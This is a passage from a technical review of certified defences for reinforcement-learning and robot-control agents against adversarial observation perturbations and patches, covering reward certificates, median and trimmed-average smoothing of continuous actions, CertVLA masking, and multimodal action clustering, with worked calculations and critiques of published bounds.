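More noise improves the guarantee only if the agent still performs well under it. If B equals the original noise level, p = 0.95 gives a guarantee of 0.74. Doubling the noise halves B/σ, but the guarantee gets worse unless the agent still reaches its score in at least 87% of unattacked episodes. Wang and colleagues observe that the average reward certified for an agent with smoothing noise is far below what the same agent earns without noise, and drops quickly to zero as the budget grows.

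### Certifying the average reward before deployment

The theorem bounds the probability of reaching one score. Kumar and colleagues apply it to many scores to bound the average reward. If the total reward is never negative, its average equals the area under the curve that gives, for each score x, the probability of earning at least x. The formula lowers each point on this curve, and the area under the lowered curve is a lower bound on the average reward under attack.

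In practice, the certifier runs the smoothed policy for m unattacked episodes and sorts the total rewards as r₁ ≤ r₂ ≤ … ≤ rₘ. For each rᵢ, it counts the share of episodes that earned at least that much. From this share it subtracts a margin of √(ln(2/α)/2m), which by the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality is enough for all scores together with confidence 1 − α. If pᵢ is the result, the average reward under attack is at least

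r₁·Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − B/σ) + Σ (rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁)·Φ(Φ⁻¹(pᵢ) − B/σ), with the sum running from i = 2 to m.

Suppose an agent earns 200 points in 60% of episodes, 100 points in 35% and nothing in the rest, for an average of 155. For B = σ, the probability of earning at least 100 points falls from 0.95 to 0.74 and that of earning 200 points falls from 0.60 to 0.23, so the guaranteed average is about 97. With 10,000 episodes and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.0136 and the guarantee drops to about 92.

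The margin matters far more at large budgets. Even if all 10,000 episodes earned the maximum, the certifier's lower bound on the probability of earning it would be at most 0.986. This caps the guaranteed average at 89% of the maximum for B = σ, 58% for B = 2σ and 21% for B = 3σ, however good the agent is. Using a million episodes would raise the cap for B = 3σ only to 50%.

Sometimes a certifier can guarantee a higher reward. In CartPole the agent earns one point for every step it keeps the pole up, so Kumar and colleagues used the Clopper–Pearson bound to estimate the probability of surviving to each of the 200 steps separately, which improved their certificates slightly. For a perfect sample, this method would raise the cap at B = 3σ from 21% to 56%.

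All this work takes place before deployment. On one graphics card, Kumar and colleagues needed 0.4 to 0.5 seconds per round of Pong, so 10,000 rounds take a little over an hour. A real robot arm that needs 20 seconds per attempt would take 56 hours for the same number, not counting the time to reset the scene. Most certifiers would use a simulator, and the guarantee would then hold for the simulated robot. The guarantee also applies to the average over many episodes, so a single attacked episode may still go badly.

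Game-playing agents usually take the last few frames as input, because a single frame doesn't show which way the ball is moving. Each frame therefore stays in the input for several steps. For their guarantee, Kumar and colleagues also assume that the attacker can alter a frame only once, when the agent first sees it. This fits an attacker who controls the camera feed but can't reach the agent's memory.

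For the guarantee to hold, the agent has to store each noisy frame and reuse it. If it drew fresh noise for the same frame at each of four steps, it would observe the attacker's change under four independent draws. By the composition rule, this would have the same effect as doubling the attacker's budget.

### Four tasks and a failure

Kumar and colleagues tested Policy Smoothing on four tasks, using 10,000 episodes and 95% confidence for each certificate. They trained the agents with noise as well.

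| Task | Input | Steps per episode | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Four measurements, last five frames | Up to 200 | One point per step with the pole up |
| Pong, one round | 84×84 grey image, last four frames | About 100 | 1 for a win, 0 for a loss |
| Freeway | 84×84 grey image, last four frames | 250 | One point per crossing |
| Mountain Car | Position and velocity, last five frames | Up to 999 | 1 if the car reaches its goal |

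In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, and the action is a continuous acceleration. A certificate that requires the action to stay exactly the same is useless there, but a bound on total reward applies without modification.

The two Atari games sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random. Kumar and colleagues point out that without this randomness, an agent could memorize a winning sequence of moves and ignore the screen, which would make it perfectly robust and make the test meaningless.

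On at least two tasks, Pong and CartPole, the smoothed agent's guaranteed average reward exceeded what an undefended agent earned under an actual attack. The comparison is fair to the undefended agent because a stronger attack could only have lowered its score.

On the full game of Pong, which ends when one player has scored 21 goals, the guarantee for the smoothed agent did not exceed the score of the undefended agent under attack. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to the theorem's worst-case assumption that one change to an observation can spoil all later rewards. In Pong, a lost round hardly affects the next, since only the paddle positions and the ball's momentum carry over. An attacker who wants to spoil every round needs a budget that grows with the square root of the number of rounds, while the noise the agent can tolerate in each frame stays the same.

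This explanation is reasonable, but a simple calculation suggests that sampling may weaken the guarantee more than the worst-case assumption does. Suppose an agent plays 25 independent rounds and wins each with probability 0.95, while an attacker can perturb the observations in each round by σ, for a total ℓ2 norm of 5σ. Bounding each round separately would guarantee 18.5 wins on average. The bound for the whole episode guarantees about 15.7 if the certifier knows the exact distribution of the number of wins, so the worst-case assumption lowers the guarantee by a little under three wins. If the certifier instead estimates the distribution from 10,000 episodes, the margin for sampling error lowers the guarantee to below 0.1. For an attack this large, the bound depends on the probabilities of very bad episodes, which are too rare to appear in a sample of this size.

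### Reward certification by convex optimization

Mu and colleagues propose ReCePS, a different way to bound the average reward. An attack replaces the distribution of noisy episodes with another. ReCePS limits the distance between the two with a divergence, which is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. It then searches for the lowest average reward among all distributions within that distance of the original.

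The search has infinitely many unknowns, but it is a convex problem, and its dual has only two unknowns, ν and η. The certifier maximizes

ν(η − E[f*(η + d − J/ν)]),

where J is the total reward of an unattacked episode, d is the largest divergence that the attack can cause and f* is a function derived from the chosen divergence. Every permitted pair of ν and η gives a valid lower bound. Mu and colleagues therefore choose the pair using 1,000 episodes and evaluate the bound on 10,000 fresh ones, with 99% confidence.

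The certificate for ℓ2 budgets uses the hockey-stick divergence. For a parameter λ ≥ 1, this divergence is the largest amount by which any event's probability under attack can exceed λ times its probability without attack. Tuning λ gives the best certificate.

Mu and colleagues report higher guarantees than Policy Smoothing gives, especially on Freeway and at large budgets. The advantage shrinks as the noise level rises, which they attribute to the greater variance of the rewards. They also argue mathematically that their bound is always at least as tight, but this can't be right in general. The bound of Kumar and colleagues is already the best possible when the certifier knows the exact distribution of the total reward. This is because, in an environment where the reward depends only on the first noisy coordinate, one attack reaches the bound for every score at once. A valid method that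 uses only the sampled rewards can therefore improve on it only by handling the sampling error better. In the example with an average of 155 points and B = σ, this could raise the guarantee by at most about five points, from 92 to 97.

Some of the reported guarantees may also be too high. The permitted values of η depend on the lowest total reward that the policy could ever earn, but the printed algorithm uses only the rewards in its sample. If every sampled episode earned 200 points, the optimization would return a bound close to 200 for any budget, even though an attack might make a rare failure common. Unless the implementation supplies the true minimum, the error would be largest at low noise levels, where bad episodes seldom appear in the sample. This would produce the same pattern that Mu and colleagues observed.

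The gain in speed is small. Computing the bound for one budget in CartPole took 0.016 seconds instead of 0.039, and on Freeway both methods took 0.03 seconds. Running the thousands of episodes takes far longer than computing the bound.

ReCePS also covers other kinds of budget. For an ℓ1 budget, which limits the sum of the absolute changes, Mu and colleagues use the total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that the attack can cause for any event. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* gives this distance as 2Φ(B/2σ) − 1. (Mu and colleagues print a slightly different formula, which is not zero when B is zero and so must contain an error.)

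The result is weaker than what Policy Smoothing already offers. The ℓ2 norm of a change never exceeds its ℓ1 norm, so the theorem of Kumar and colleagues also applies to an ℓ1 budget. For p = 0.95 and B = σ, that theorem guarantees 0.74, while the bound based on total variation distance guarantees 0.57.

Mu and colleagues also consider an attacker who can replace a limited number of the agent's actions. The agent defends itself by sometimes choosing a different action at random, and the bound uses a third divergence, the Rényi divergence. They tested this in CartPole, where the agent has only two actions.

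ReCePS and its 2026 extension to risk-averse objectives both place the attacker's whole budget in the first step. This is valid for ℓ2 and ℓ1 budgets, because the adaptive Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that using the budget in later steps can't do more harm. The extension claims to cover every ℓp norm with finite p, but for p above 2 an attacker gains by spreading the change over several steps. With an ℓ4 budget, spreading it over 200 steps instead of one makes the total ℓ2 norm 3.8 times as large, which an analysis of the first step alone doesn't account for.

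## Smoothing continuous actions with means, medians and trimmed averages

A guarantee on total reward does not limit any single command. An engineer working on lane keeping may also need to know how far a slightly altered camera image can turn the steering wheel.

Most methods for continuous actions combine the outputs numerically and guarantee that the combined action stays inside an interval. If the action consists of several numbers, the intervals form a box. The engineer could instead imitate the vote used for discrete actions by dividing the range of steering angles into one-degree bins and choosing the fullest. However, outputs of 1.99° and 2.01° might then fall into different bins and count as disagreement, just as 2° and −30° would. A close vote between neighbouring bins would give a tiny certified radius, even though either bin would be acceptable.

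Suppose that a steering policy receives nine noisy copies of one image and returns these angles in degrees, with positive values to the left:

−30, 1.0, 1.4, 1.7, 2.0, 2.2, 2.5, 2.9, 3.3

The steering can turn 30° either way. Eight copies call for a slight left turn and one calls for a full right turn.

### The mean

The simplest rule takes the mean of f(x + ε) over the noise, where f is the base policy. *RS-Reg* (Rekavandi, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2024) and *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) both start from this definition. In the example the mean is −1.4°, a slight right turn that no copy produced. Without the extreme output it would be 2.1°. If outputs were not limited to 30°, a single value of −300° would move the mean to −31°. Because one value can move the mean any distance, its breakdown point is zero.

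A guarantee for the mean therefore needs a lower limit l and an upper limit u on the outputs. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, give the bound for an attack of ℓ2 norm at most r. Let g be the mean on the clean input and m = (g − l)/(u − l) its position within the range, from 0 to 1. Under attack, the mean stays between

l + (u − l)·Φ(Φ⁻¹(m) − r/σ) and l + (u − l)·Φ(Φ⁻¹(m) + r/σ).

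This is the same rescaling that CROP applies to action values. If the nine outputs were the complete distribution, an attack of norm 0.5σ could move the mean anywhere from −12.7° to 10.2° according to this formula. The interval would be about as wide if all nine outputs were exactly 2°, running from −9.7° to 13.2°. This is because the formula uses only the mean and the range of allowed steering angles, so it also has to cover a policy with the same mean that steers fully left on some noisy images and fully right on the rest.

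Chiang and colleagues point out that the interval is widest when the mean is in the middle of the range. For steering, the middle is straight ahead, which is how a car drives most of the time. The interval is 23° wide when the mean is 0°, but under 10° when the mean is 25°.

A certifier who knows the whole distribution of outputs can compute a tighter interval. The area formula that Kumar and colleagues use for average reward works for any bounded quantity, and in the example it narrows the interval to between −5.6° and 1.0°. The outlier still pulls the interval to the right. The output range also still matters in practice, because a finite sample can't rule out rare extreme outputs.

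Averaging can still help against real attacks. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) averaged 20 noisy predictions of where another vehicle would drive. On recordings from German roundabouts, an attack that could shift the vehicle's past positions by up to 0.25 m raised the average error of one prediction model, Trajectron++, from 0.12 m to 4.99 m. Averaging with position noise of σ = 0.25 m reduced the error under attack to 1.41 m but raised the error without an attack to 0.34 m.

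With a different model, ADAPT, the same noise more than doubled the error under attack, from 0.66 m to 1.58 m. Adding the noise to the vehicle's control inputs instead, so that the noisy paths remained drivable, reduced the error to 0.54 m. Schumann and colleagues conclude that smoothing consistently improves robustness without reducing accuracy, but this is true only if the user picks the right kind of noise for each model. Even without an attack, the error of Trajectron++ on the roundabouts rose with every setting.

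### The median and other percentiles

The median of the nine outputs is 2.0°. It would still be 2.0° if the extreme output were −300°, so the median's guarantee holds without any limits on the outputs.

Chiang and colleagues derive the guarantee by asking, for each angle y, whether the output for a noisy copy of the input is at most y. Answering this yes-or-no question is a two-class classification problem, so the argument of Cohen and colleagues applies. If the answer is yes with probability q on the clean input, it is yes with probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − r/σ) under attack.

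To bound the p-th percentile from above, choose y so that q = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ). The attack then leaves at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − r/σ) = p of the outputs at or below y, so the attacked p-th percentile can't exceed y. The same argument gives the lower limit. Under any attack of norm up to r, the p-th percentile therefore stays between the clean percentiles

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ).

For the median, p = 0.5 and Φ⁻¹(p) = 0. At r = 0.5σ, the limits are Φ(−0.5) ≈ 0.31 and Φ(0.5) ≈ 0.69, so the attacked median lies between the clean 31st and 69th percentiles. At r = σ, it lies between the 16th and the 84th.

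If the nine outputs were the complete distribution, the 31st percentile would be the third-lowest value and the 69th the third-highest. The interval would run from 1.4° to 2.5°, compared with −12.7° to 10.2° for the mean. The percentile interval's width depends on how close the middle outputs are to each other. If all the outputs were 2°, the interval would shrink to that single value.

Nine copies are too few to certify this. For 95% confidence at each end, the certifier would have to use the lowest and highest outputs, −30° and 3.3°. With 100 copies, the interval would run from roughly the 23rd to the 78th output in sorted order.

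Chiang and colleagues developed median smoothing for object detectors, which draw boxes around the objects in an image. They used 2,000 noisy copies per image with σ = 0.25 and certified changes of norm up to 0.36, so their limits on the median lay near the 7th and 93rd percentiles. They measured quality by average precision, which combines the share of objects a detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct. Smoothing reduced the average precision of the detector YOLOv3 from 48.7% to 31.9%, and the guaranteed average precision under attack was only 4.2%. An actual attack lowered the share of objects found by 1.1%. They infer that the guarantee is probably loose, but the attack used only five noisy samples to estimate each gradient, and a stronger one might have done more damage.

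When an action has several components, the controller takes the median of each separately, so the result can be an action that no copy produced. If three copies each produce a 1 cm gripper movement, each along a different axis, the median along every axis is zero and the gripper stays still.

### Trimmed averages and the chance of an acceptable action

Chiang and colleagues' interval applies to the exact median over all possible noise, but a controller that only has time to process nine noisy copies of the observation gets a slightly different median each time it draws new noise. With *RS-Reg*, the user instead defines an accepted range for the action, and the method bounds the probability that the action falls inside it.

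For a single noisy copy, whether the output is acceptable is another yes-or-no question. If the answer is yes with probability pA on the clean input, it stays yes with probability at least P under any attack of norm up to

σ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(P)).

For the mean, *RS-Reg* assumes that outputs are bounded and calculates how many can be unacceptable before the mean may leave the accepted range. Suppose the accepted steering range is −3° to 7° and acceptable outputs average 2°. The lower limit is 5° below that average and an output of −30° is 32° below it, so the mean leaves the range once more than 5/32 of the outputs, about 16%, are −30°. With nine copies, the mean stays in the range if one output is −30°, but not if two are. The mean of −1.4° in the example is within this range.

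The acceptable outputs may not average 2°, since an attack could push them all towards one edge of the range. *RS-Reg* also offers a certificate without this assumption, but it accepts a wider range of outputs. When Rekavandi, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein tested estimates of a camera's position from a photograph, the nominal tolerance was 5 m, but the certificate they used allowed 15 m. Averaging made the position estimates more accurate, but its certified radii were smaller than those for a single noisy copy, because the assumed output range was 100 m wide.

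Trimming removes the need for an output range. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized α-Smoothing for Regression Models*, Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues (2024) sort the N outputs, discard a fraction α from each end and average the rest. The result is the ordinary mean when α = 0 and becomes the median as α approaches one half. In the steering example, discarding one output from each end gives an average of 1.96°.

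The guarantee depends on the number of unacceptable outputs. Let k be the number of outputs discarded from each end. If at most k outputs are unacceptable, trimming removes all of them, even if they all lie on the same side. The remaining outputs are in the accepted range, and so is their average. If more than k are unacceptable, one may remain, and the proof then assumes that the average is unacceptable. If each output is acceptable with probability q under attack, the probability that the trimmed average is acceptable is at least the probability that a binomial count with N trials and failure rate 1 − q is at most k.

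The table applies this to nine copies. About 96% of outputs are acceptable on the clean input, and an attack of norm 0.5σ can reduce the share to 90%. The last column gives the largest attack for which the combined action is still acceptable with probability 0.9.

| Combining rule | Guaranteed probability at 0.5σ | Radius for probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| One noisy copy, no combining | 0.90 | 0.50σ |
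| Mean of nine | 0.39 | None |
| One output removed from each end | 0.77 | 0.23σ |
| Two removed from each end | 0.95 | 0.65σ |
| Three removed from each end | 0.99 | 0.98σ |
| Median of nine | 0.999 | 1.26σ |

Too little trimming gives a weaker guarantee than a single noisy copy. Rekavandi and colleagues calculate that with 50 copies and q = 0.9, trimming must remove about 14% from each end before it improves the guarantee.

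By this measure the median is always best. But when the outputs have no outliers, trimming less improves accuracy, because an average over many outputs varies less from one noise draw to the next. For normally distributed outputs, the median needs about 57% more copies to be as steady as the mean.

Rekavandi and colleagues used settings close to the median, so their experiments don't test this compromise. Their simulation used five outputs and α = 0.35, which under their rounding rule removes two outputs from each end and leaves only the median. For camera positions they used ten outputs and the same α, which removes three or four from each end, depending on how 3.5 is rounded. Trimming gave lower certified errors than a single noisy copy in all three outdoor scenes, so the tests mainly support the median. Each certificate had a statistical confidence of only 75%.

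Both works guarantee each component of the action separately. If each of a robot's seven action components is acceptable with probability 0.8, every action could still have at least one unacceptable component. Counting a noisy output as acceptable only if all seven components are acceptable fixes this. The same binomial formula then covers the whole box, because if at most k outputs are bad, each component has at most k bad values.

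The certified radius also depends on how the attack budget is measured. Rekavandi and colleagues extend the certificate to ℓ∞ attacks by dividing the radius by the square root of the number of input values. An 84×84 colour image has 21,168 values, so the divisor is about 145. With σ = 0.25, even the table's radius of 1.26σ would cover changes of only about half a brightness level per value. The patterns that Kalra and colleagues used against robot policies changed values by up to 16 levels.

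All these rules assume that the good actions lie close together. If some copies lead to steering left around an obstacle and others to steering right, the mean action can steer straight at it. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines the outputs within each cluster separately.

### From a bounded action to a bounded trajectory

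An interval around each command limits the path of the machine only if the machine corrects its errors faster than the attacker can add new ones. A cart that follows a lane shows how. Let yₜ be its sideways distance from the lane centre in centimetres at step t. Let dₜ be the difference in degrees between the command it executes and the one it would have executed in the same position without an attack. Suppose that

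yₜ₊₁ = 0.9·yₜ + 2·dₜ.

The factor 0.9 describes the cart and its policy together, since without an attack the policy removes a tenth of the offset at each step. If every |dₜ| is at most D and the cart starts at the centre, then

|yₜ| ≤ 2D(1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 2D/(1 − 0.9) = 20D.

In the steering example, the median could move by at most 0.6°. If this limit holds at every step, the cart stays within 12 cm of the centre. An attacker who always pushes in the same direction can bring the cart's distance from the centre arbitrarily close to 12 cm, so no smaller bound holds.

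The limit is the same for 100 steps as for 1,000, whereas the reward guarantee of Kumar and colleagues decays with the length of the episode. Their theorem also covers environments that never recover from a wrong action, but the cart gradually recovers from each error, and only 12% of the offset remains after 20 steps.

Without this recovery, the same small errors accumulate. The cart could be 2.4 m off after 200 steps if the factor were 1, and more than 30 m off after 100 steps if it were 1.05. A system with several state variables recovers if every eigenvalue of its closed-loop matrix has an absolute value below 1, and a sum of matrix norms then replaces the factor of 20.

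As with discrete actions, certifying one unattacked run isn't enough, because the attack takes the cart to other positions. The controller can instead compute the interval around each image it receives, and that interval must contain the median action for the true image. This requires enough noisy copies of the image at every step.

A guarantee that holds only with some probability is likely to be violated occasionally over a long run. If each command is acceptable with probability 0.99 and failures are independent, the chance of 200 acceptable commands in a row is 13%. In the lane example, a single command of −30° instead of 2° would shift the cart by 64 cm, and it would take 16 steps for the shift to fall below 12 cm. Whether this is tolerable depends on what is beside the lane.

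Robot arms that handle objects seldom fit such a model, because the effects of an error such as knocking over a can don't fade with time. Behaviour cloning also provides no proof that the trained policy corrects its own errors.

### CertVLA: consistent actions under masks

*CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) certifies continuous actions for vision-language-action models. These networks take camera images and a written instruction, and output an action chunk, which is a short sequence of future actions. The robot executes some or all of the chunk before running the model again. The method masks parts of the image instead of adding noise, because it is designed for attackers who place a patch or a patterned object in the scene. Such an attacker may change the affected pixels arbitrarily, as long as they fit inside a square of known size in each camera image.

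The masks are squares at fixed positions, with enough overlap that at least one of them hides the entire patch wherever it is. For example, masks 75 pixels wide at intervals of 38 pixels can hide any patch up to 38 pixels wide. The controller doesn't know which mask hides the patch, so it proceeds as follows:

1. It covers the image with one mask and computes an action chunk, the anchor.
2. It adds each possible second mask in turn and computes the action chunk again.
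3. If all these chunks are close enough to the anchor, it executes the anchor and marks the decision as certified. Otherwise it tries the next first mask.
4. If no first mask passes, it executes the anchor with the smallest recorded disagreement and marks the decision as uncertified.

One of the second masks must have hidden the patch, so the chunk computed with that mask is unaffected by the attack. The anchor is close to that chunk. The guarantee holds for any patch pattern, even if an adaptive attacker moves the patch between decisions.

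Masks change the action even without an attack, so "close enough" needs a definition. Hiding the gripper usually changes the action more than hiding an empty corner of the table. For each pair of masks, Lu and colleagues measure how much the second mask changes the action in unattacked episodes, and take the 95th percentile as that pair's normal variation. During operation, they divide each disagreement by this value. They call this position-normalized consistency, where "position" refers to the masks, not the robot.

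They then set one threshold for whole episodes. For each unattacked episode in a separate set, they find the smallest threshold at which every decision would have been certified. They sort these n values and use the one with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. By a standard result on conformal calibration, a new unattacked episode is certified at every decision with probability at least 1 − α, if it comes from the same process as the calibration episodes. They choose α = 0.5, so the guaranteed probability is only 50%. A smaller α would raise it, but the higher threshold would accept actions further from the attack-free ones.

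This condition is hard to meet exactly because the defended robot executes anchors selected with the threshold, so it may visit different states from those in episodes recorded before the threshold was set. The difference affects only how often unattacked episodes pass, because the guarantee against patches doesn't depend on the calibration data.

Lu and colleagues tested four models on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. The table gives success rates under attack, averaged over four groups of ten tasks. The second figure in each pair counts only the successful episodes in which every decision was certified.

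| Model | Patch: success / certified | Object texture: success / certified |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, retrained with masks | 94% / 82.5% | 70.25% / 56.25% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94% / 94% | 78% / 76.75% |
| π0 | 83.5% / 61.75% | 84% / 62.5% |
| π0.5 | 90.75% / 76.5% | 94.5% / 88.5% |

A different patch could lower the certified rates by making more decisions fail the check. The controller would then fall back on uncertified actions for those decisions. But no patch within the size limit can make the controller certify an action far from every attack-free prediction.

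In a pick-and-place task on a real arm, π0.5 succeeded in 90% of trials without a patch and 40% with one. CertVLA raised the success rate under attack to 60%, with 30% certified. Each condition had ten trials, so the improvement is two trials and could easily be due to chance.

A certified episode can also fail. Lu and colleagues guarantee success only if the robot completes the task whenever each action stays within the tolerance of an attack-free prediction made with two masks. An engineer could prove such a condition for the cart in its lane from the factor 0.9 and the lane's width. For a model that handles objects, it remains an assumption, and it may not hold if the masks hide the object the robot has to grasp.

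## What averaging does when several actions are right

A cart drives towards a pillar and can pass it on either side. The steering action is a number from −1 to 1, where +1 passes the pillar on the left, −1 passes it on the right and 0 drives straight into it. Suppose the policy returns +1 for 60% of the noisy copies of an observation and −1 for the other 40%. The mean action is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which is nearly straight ahead. The policy never returned this action for any copy, and it is worse than both of the actions the policy did return.

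Roboticists call such a distribution of actions multimodal and each cluster of good actions an action mode. The guarantee for the mean still holds, but it only limits how far an attack can move the action from 0.2, and the cart hits the pillar at 0.2 even without an attack.

### Why policies represent several modes

Demonstrations are often multimodal because people solve the same task in different ways. Suppose 60 of 100 demonstrators pass a pillar on the left, coded as +1, and 40 pass it on the right, coded as −1. A policy trained by regression picks the single action a that minimizes the average squared error, 0.6(a − 1)² + 0.4(a + 1)². The minimum is at a = 0.2, so the policy steers into the pillar.

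Vanilla BC struggles with such data, as Patil, Kalra and colleagues (2025) note in *How vulnerable is my policy?*, the first version of the study by Kalra and colleagues. The newer policies avoid the problem in different ways. LSTM-GMM can output one Gaussian near +1 with a weight of 60% and another near −1 with 40%, then sample from the mixture. Implicit BC can give good scores to both +1 and −1, and VQ-BeT can use a separate code for each.

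In Diffusion Policy, each denoising step moves the action towards actions that are more likely given the demonstrations. A random start near +0.5 usually ends near +1, and one near −0.5 usually ends near −1. Across many runs, the policy produces both modes but rarely anything in between.

Averaging many outputs undoes this. Patil and colleagues used a Diffusion Policy with 100 denoising steps, so a defender who averages 100 of its outputs runs the network 10,000 times to get roughly the action that Vanilla BC would return in one run. They suggest this is why smoothing helped so little on Push-T, a simulated task in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block to a target.

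### Two sources of spread

The policy's actions can differ across the noisy copies because the policy samples its actions at random or because the added noise changes what it observes. A Diffusion Policy may pass the pillar on the left in one run and on the right in the next, even if it receives the same image. This variation would remain even if the defender reduced σ to zero.

A deterministic policy always gives the same action for the same image, but noise can push the image across a decision boundary. For example, a policy might steer left whenever the pillar appears to the right of the image centre, and right otherwise. If the true image lies a distance z from this boundary, a share Φ(z/σ) of the noisy copies stays on the same side as the true image. This share is 60% at z = 0.25σ and 98% at z = 2σ. A deterministic policy's actions therefore split only near a boundary, whereas those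 of a policy that samples may split wherever the demonstrators disagreed.

An engineer can tell the sources of spread apart by running the policy repeatedly on one clean observation. Any spread then comes from the policy's own sampling, and giving every noisy copy of the observation the same random numbers removes it. With LSTM-GMM, all copies would then pick the same Gaussian unless the input noise shifted the mixture weights enough to change the pick. For each fixed set of random numbers, the policy is a deterministic function of the observation, so the guarantee for the median applies.

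The distinction also matters for certification. Under the usual bound, an attack of norm 0.5σ might cut a mode's share from 60% to 40%. If the 60% comes entirely from a random draw that does not depend on the observation, no attack on the observation can change it. Figueiredo and colleagues draw new random numbers for every noisy copy and certify the combined distribution, so their bound must allow for the larger change.

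### How the combining rules compare

Suppose the cart clears the pillar only if its action is at least 0.5 in either direction. The table gives the probability of each outcome when each noisy output is +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4.

| Combining rule | Hits the pillar | Passes left | Passes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One noisy copy | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| Mean of 30 | 96% | 4% | 0% |
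| 20% of 30 removed from each end | 71% | 29% | under 1% |
| 40% of 30 removed from each end | 24% | 71% | 5% |
| Median of 31 | 0% | 87% | 13% |

The mean gets worse with more copies. With nine copies, random variation still pushes the mean past 0.5 in about a quarter of cases, but with 100 copies it stays near 0.2 almost every time.

Trimming is meant to remove outliers, but the outputs on the less common side are not outliers. Removing 40% from each end of 30 sorted outputs leaves six. If all six are +1, their average is +1; if one is −1, the average is 0.67; if two are −1, it is 0.33, and so on down to −1. Figueiredo and colleagues describe these evenly spaced values for a trimmed average over two modes. In their example, which has the same 60/40 split, about 40% of the trimmed averages fall between the modes.

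The median does well in the table because one of the two tight clusters nearly always contains more than half of the outputs, and the median then lies inside that cluster. This also holds for actions with several components. But with three clusters, none may have a majority, and the median can then combine components from different clusters. This happened with the three gripper movements in the previous section, where the median of (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1) is (0,0,0).

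Averaging can be unsafe even when the actions don't form separate modes. *On the Sample Complexity of Imitation Learning for Smoothed Model Predictive Control* (2023) considers controllers that plan ahead by repeatedly solving an optimization problem while keeping the machine within set limits. It warns that averaging such a controller over noisy states may violate those limits and lose stability. Suppose a controller does nothing while a cart is inside its lane and steers back with full force at the edge. When the cart is exactly at the edge, about half of the noisy copies of its position fall inside the lane, so the averaged controller steers back with about half the force. Each copy's action is right for that copy's position, but the cart's actual position requires full force. *Improved Sample Complexity of Imitation Learning for Barrier Model Predictive Control* (2024) attributes two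 disadvantages of randomized smoothing to oversmoothing the controller. Both papers use smoothing to make a controller easier to imitate, not to resist attacks, but the averaged controller is the same.

### Clustered α-smoothing

Figueiredo and colleagues propose to average only outputs that belong to the same mode. Their method, clustered α-smoothing, chooses an action as follows:

1. Run the base policy on N noisy copies of the observation.
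2. Assign each output to a cluster.
3. Within each cluster, sort the values of each action component, remove a fraction α from each end and average the rest.
4. Draw one cluster at random, with a probability equal to its share of the N outputs, and execute its average.

Suppose that ten noisy copies give these steering actions:

−1.1, −1.0, −1.0, −0.3, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3

The four negative values form one cluster and the six positive values another. With α = 0.25, the method removes a quarter of the values, rounded down, from each end of each cluster, which is one value per end in both. The remaining values average −1.0 in the first cluster and 1.075 in the second, which is possible because this cart can steer slightly beyond ±1. The cart executes −1.0 with probability 0.4 and 1.075 with probability 0.6. The stray output of −0.3 has no effect on either average.

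The method rounds down the number of outputs it trims, which leaves small clusters unprotected. At α = 0.2, it trims nothing from a cluster with fewer than five outputs, so a single bad output can shift the cluster's average.

The clusters come from a separate, larger sample, which contained 4,000 outputs in the quadrotor test described below. A standard algorithm, DBSCAN, finds regions where outputs are densely packed. The certifier then fits a box around most of the outputs in each region. Any later output belongs to the cluster with the nearest box. With only one cluster, the method is identical to the α-smoothing of Rekavandi and colleagues.

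Choosing a cluster at random makes more sense for prediction than for control. If another vehicle will probably wait but may turn, a prediction of its path should include both possibilities. A cart has to pass the pillar on one side, and it need not choose the less common side 40% of the time. It could instead execute the average of the largest cluster, so that the side is chosen by vote. Figueiredo and colleagues mention defences for language models that discard small clusters in this way, but reject the idea for safety-critical settings because the behaviour in small clusters matters there.

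### The guarantee and the cost of extra clusters

The guarantee covers the probability that the executed action lies inside one of the boxes. For cluster m, let vₘ be the share of noisy outputs that fall in the cluster, and bₘ the share that fall in its box. An attack of ℓ2 norm r can lower bₘ to at worst Φ(Φ⁻¹(bₘ) − r/σ). It can move vₘ anywhere between Φ(Φ⁻¹(vₘ) − r/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(vₘ) + r/σ), as long as the shares of all clusters still add up to 1. For every attack of this size, the probability of an action inside a box is at least the smallest possible value of

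Σₘ Σₛ (s/N) · P(s of the N outputs fall in cluster m) · P(at most ⌊αs⌋ of these s lie outside its box),

where s runs from 1 to N and ⌊αs⌋ is αs rounded down. The factor s/N is the probability of drawing the cluster. The last factor is the condition for trimming to remove every bad output, as in ordinary α-smoothing. Both probabilities are binomial, and the certifier searches over the permitted cluster shares for the worst case.

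The bound does not guarantee which box the action will be in. At r = 0.5σ, an attacker may be able to reduce the left side's share from 60% to 40%, changing the side the cart usually takes. This is harmless if both sides are equally good. If one side leads to a longer or riskier route, the attacker can do harm by influencing the choice of side, without ever causing an action outside the boxes.

Additional clusters weaken the guarantee. For example, suppose the sample is very large, 95% of the outputs lie in boxes, and α = 0.2. A cluster's average is safe as long as less than 20% of its outputs lie outside its box. With one cluster, an attacker has to lower the share in the box from 95% to 80%, which requires a perturbation with a norm of at least 0.80σ.

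With two equal clusters, each cluster holds 50% of the outputs and each box holds 47.5%. At a norm of just over 0.10σ, the bound allows the first box's share to fall to 43% while the first cluster's share rises to 54%. One fifth of the cluster's outputs can then lie outside its box, and the guaranteed probability drops from nearly 1 to below one half. Beyond 0.19σ, both clusters may fail at once, so there is no guarantee.

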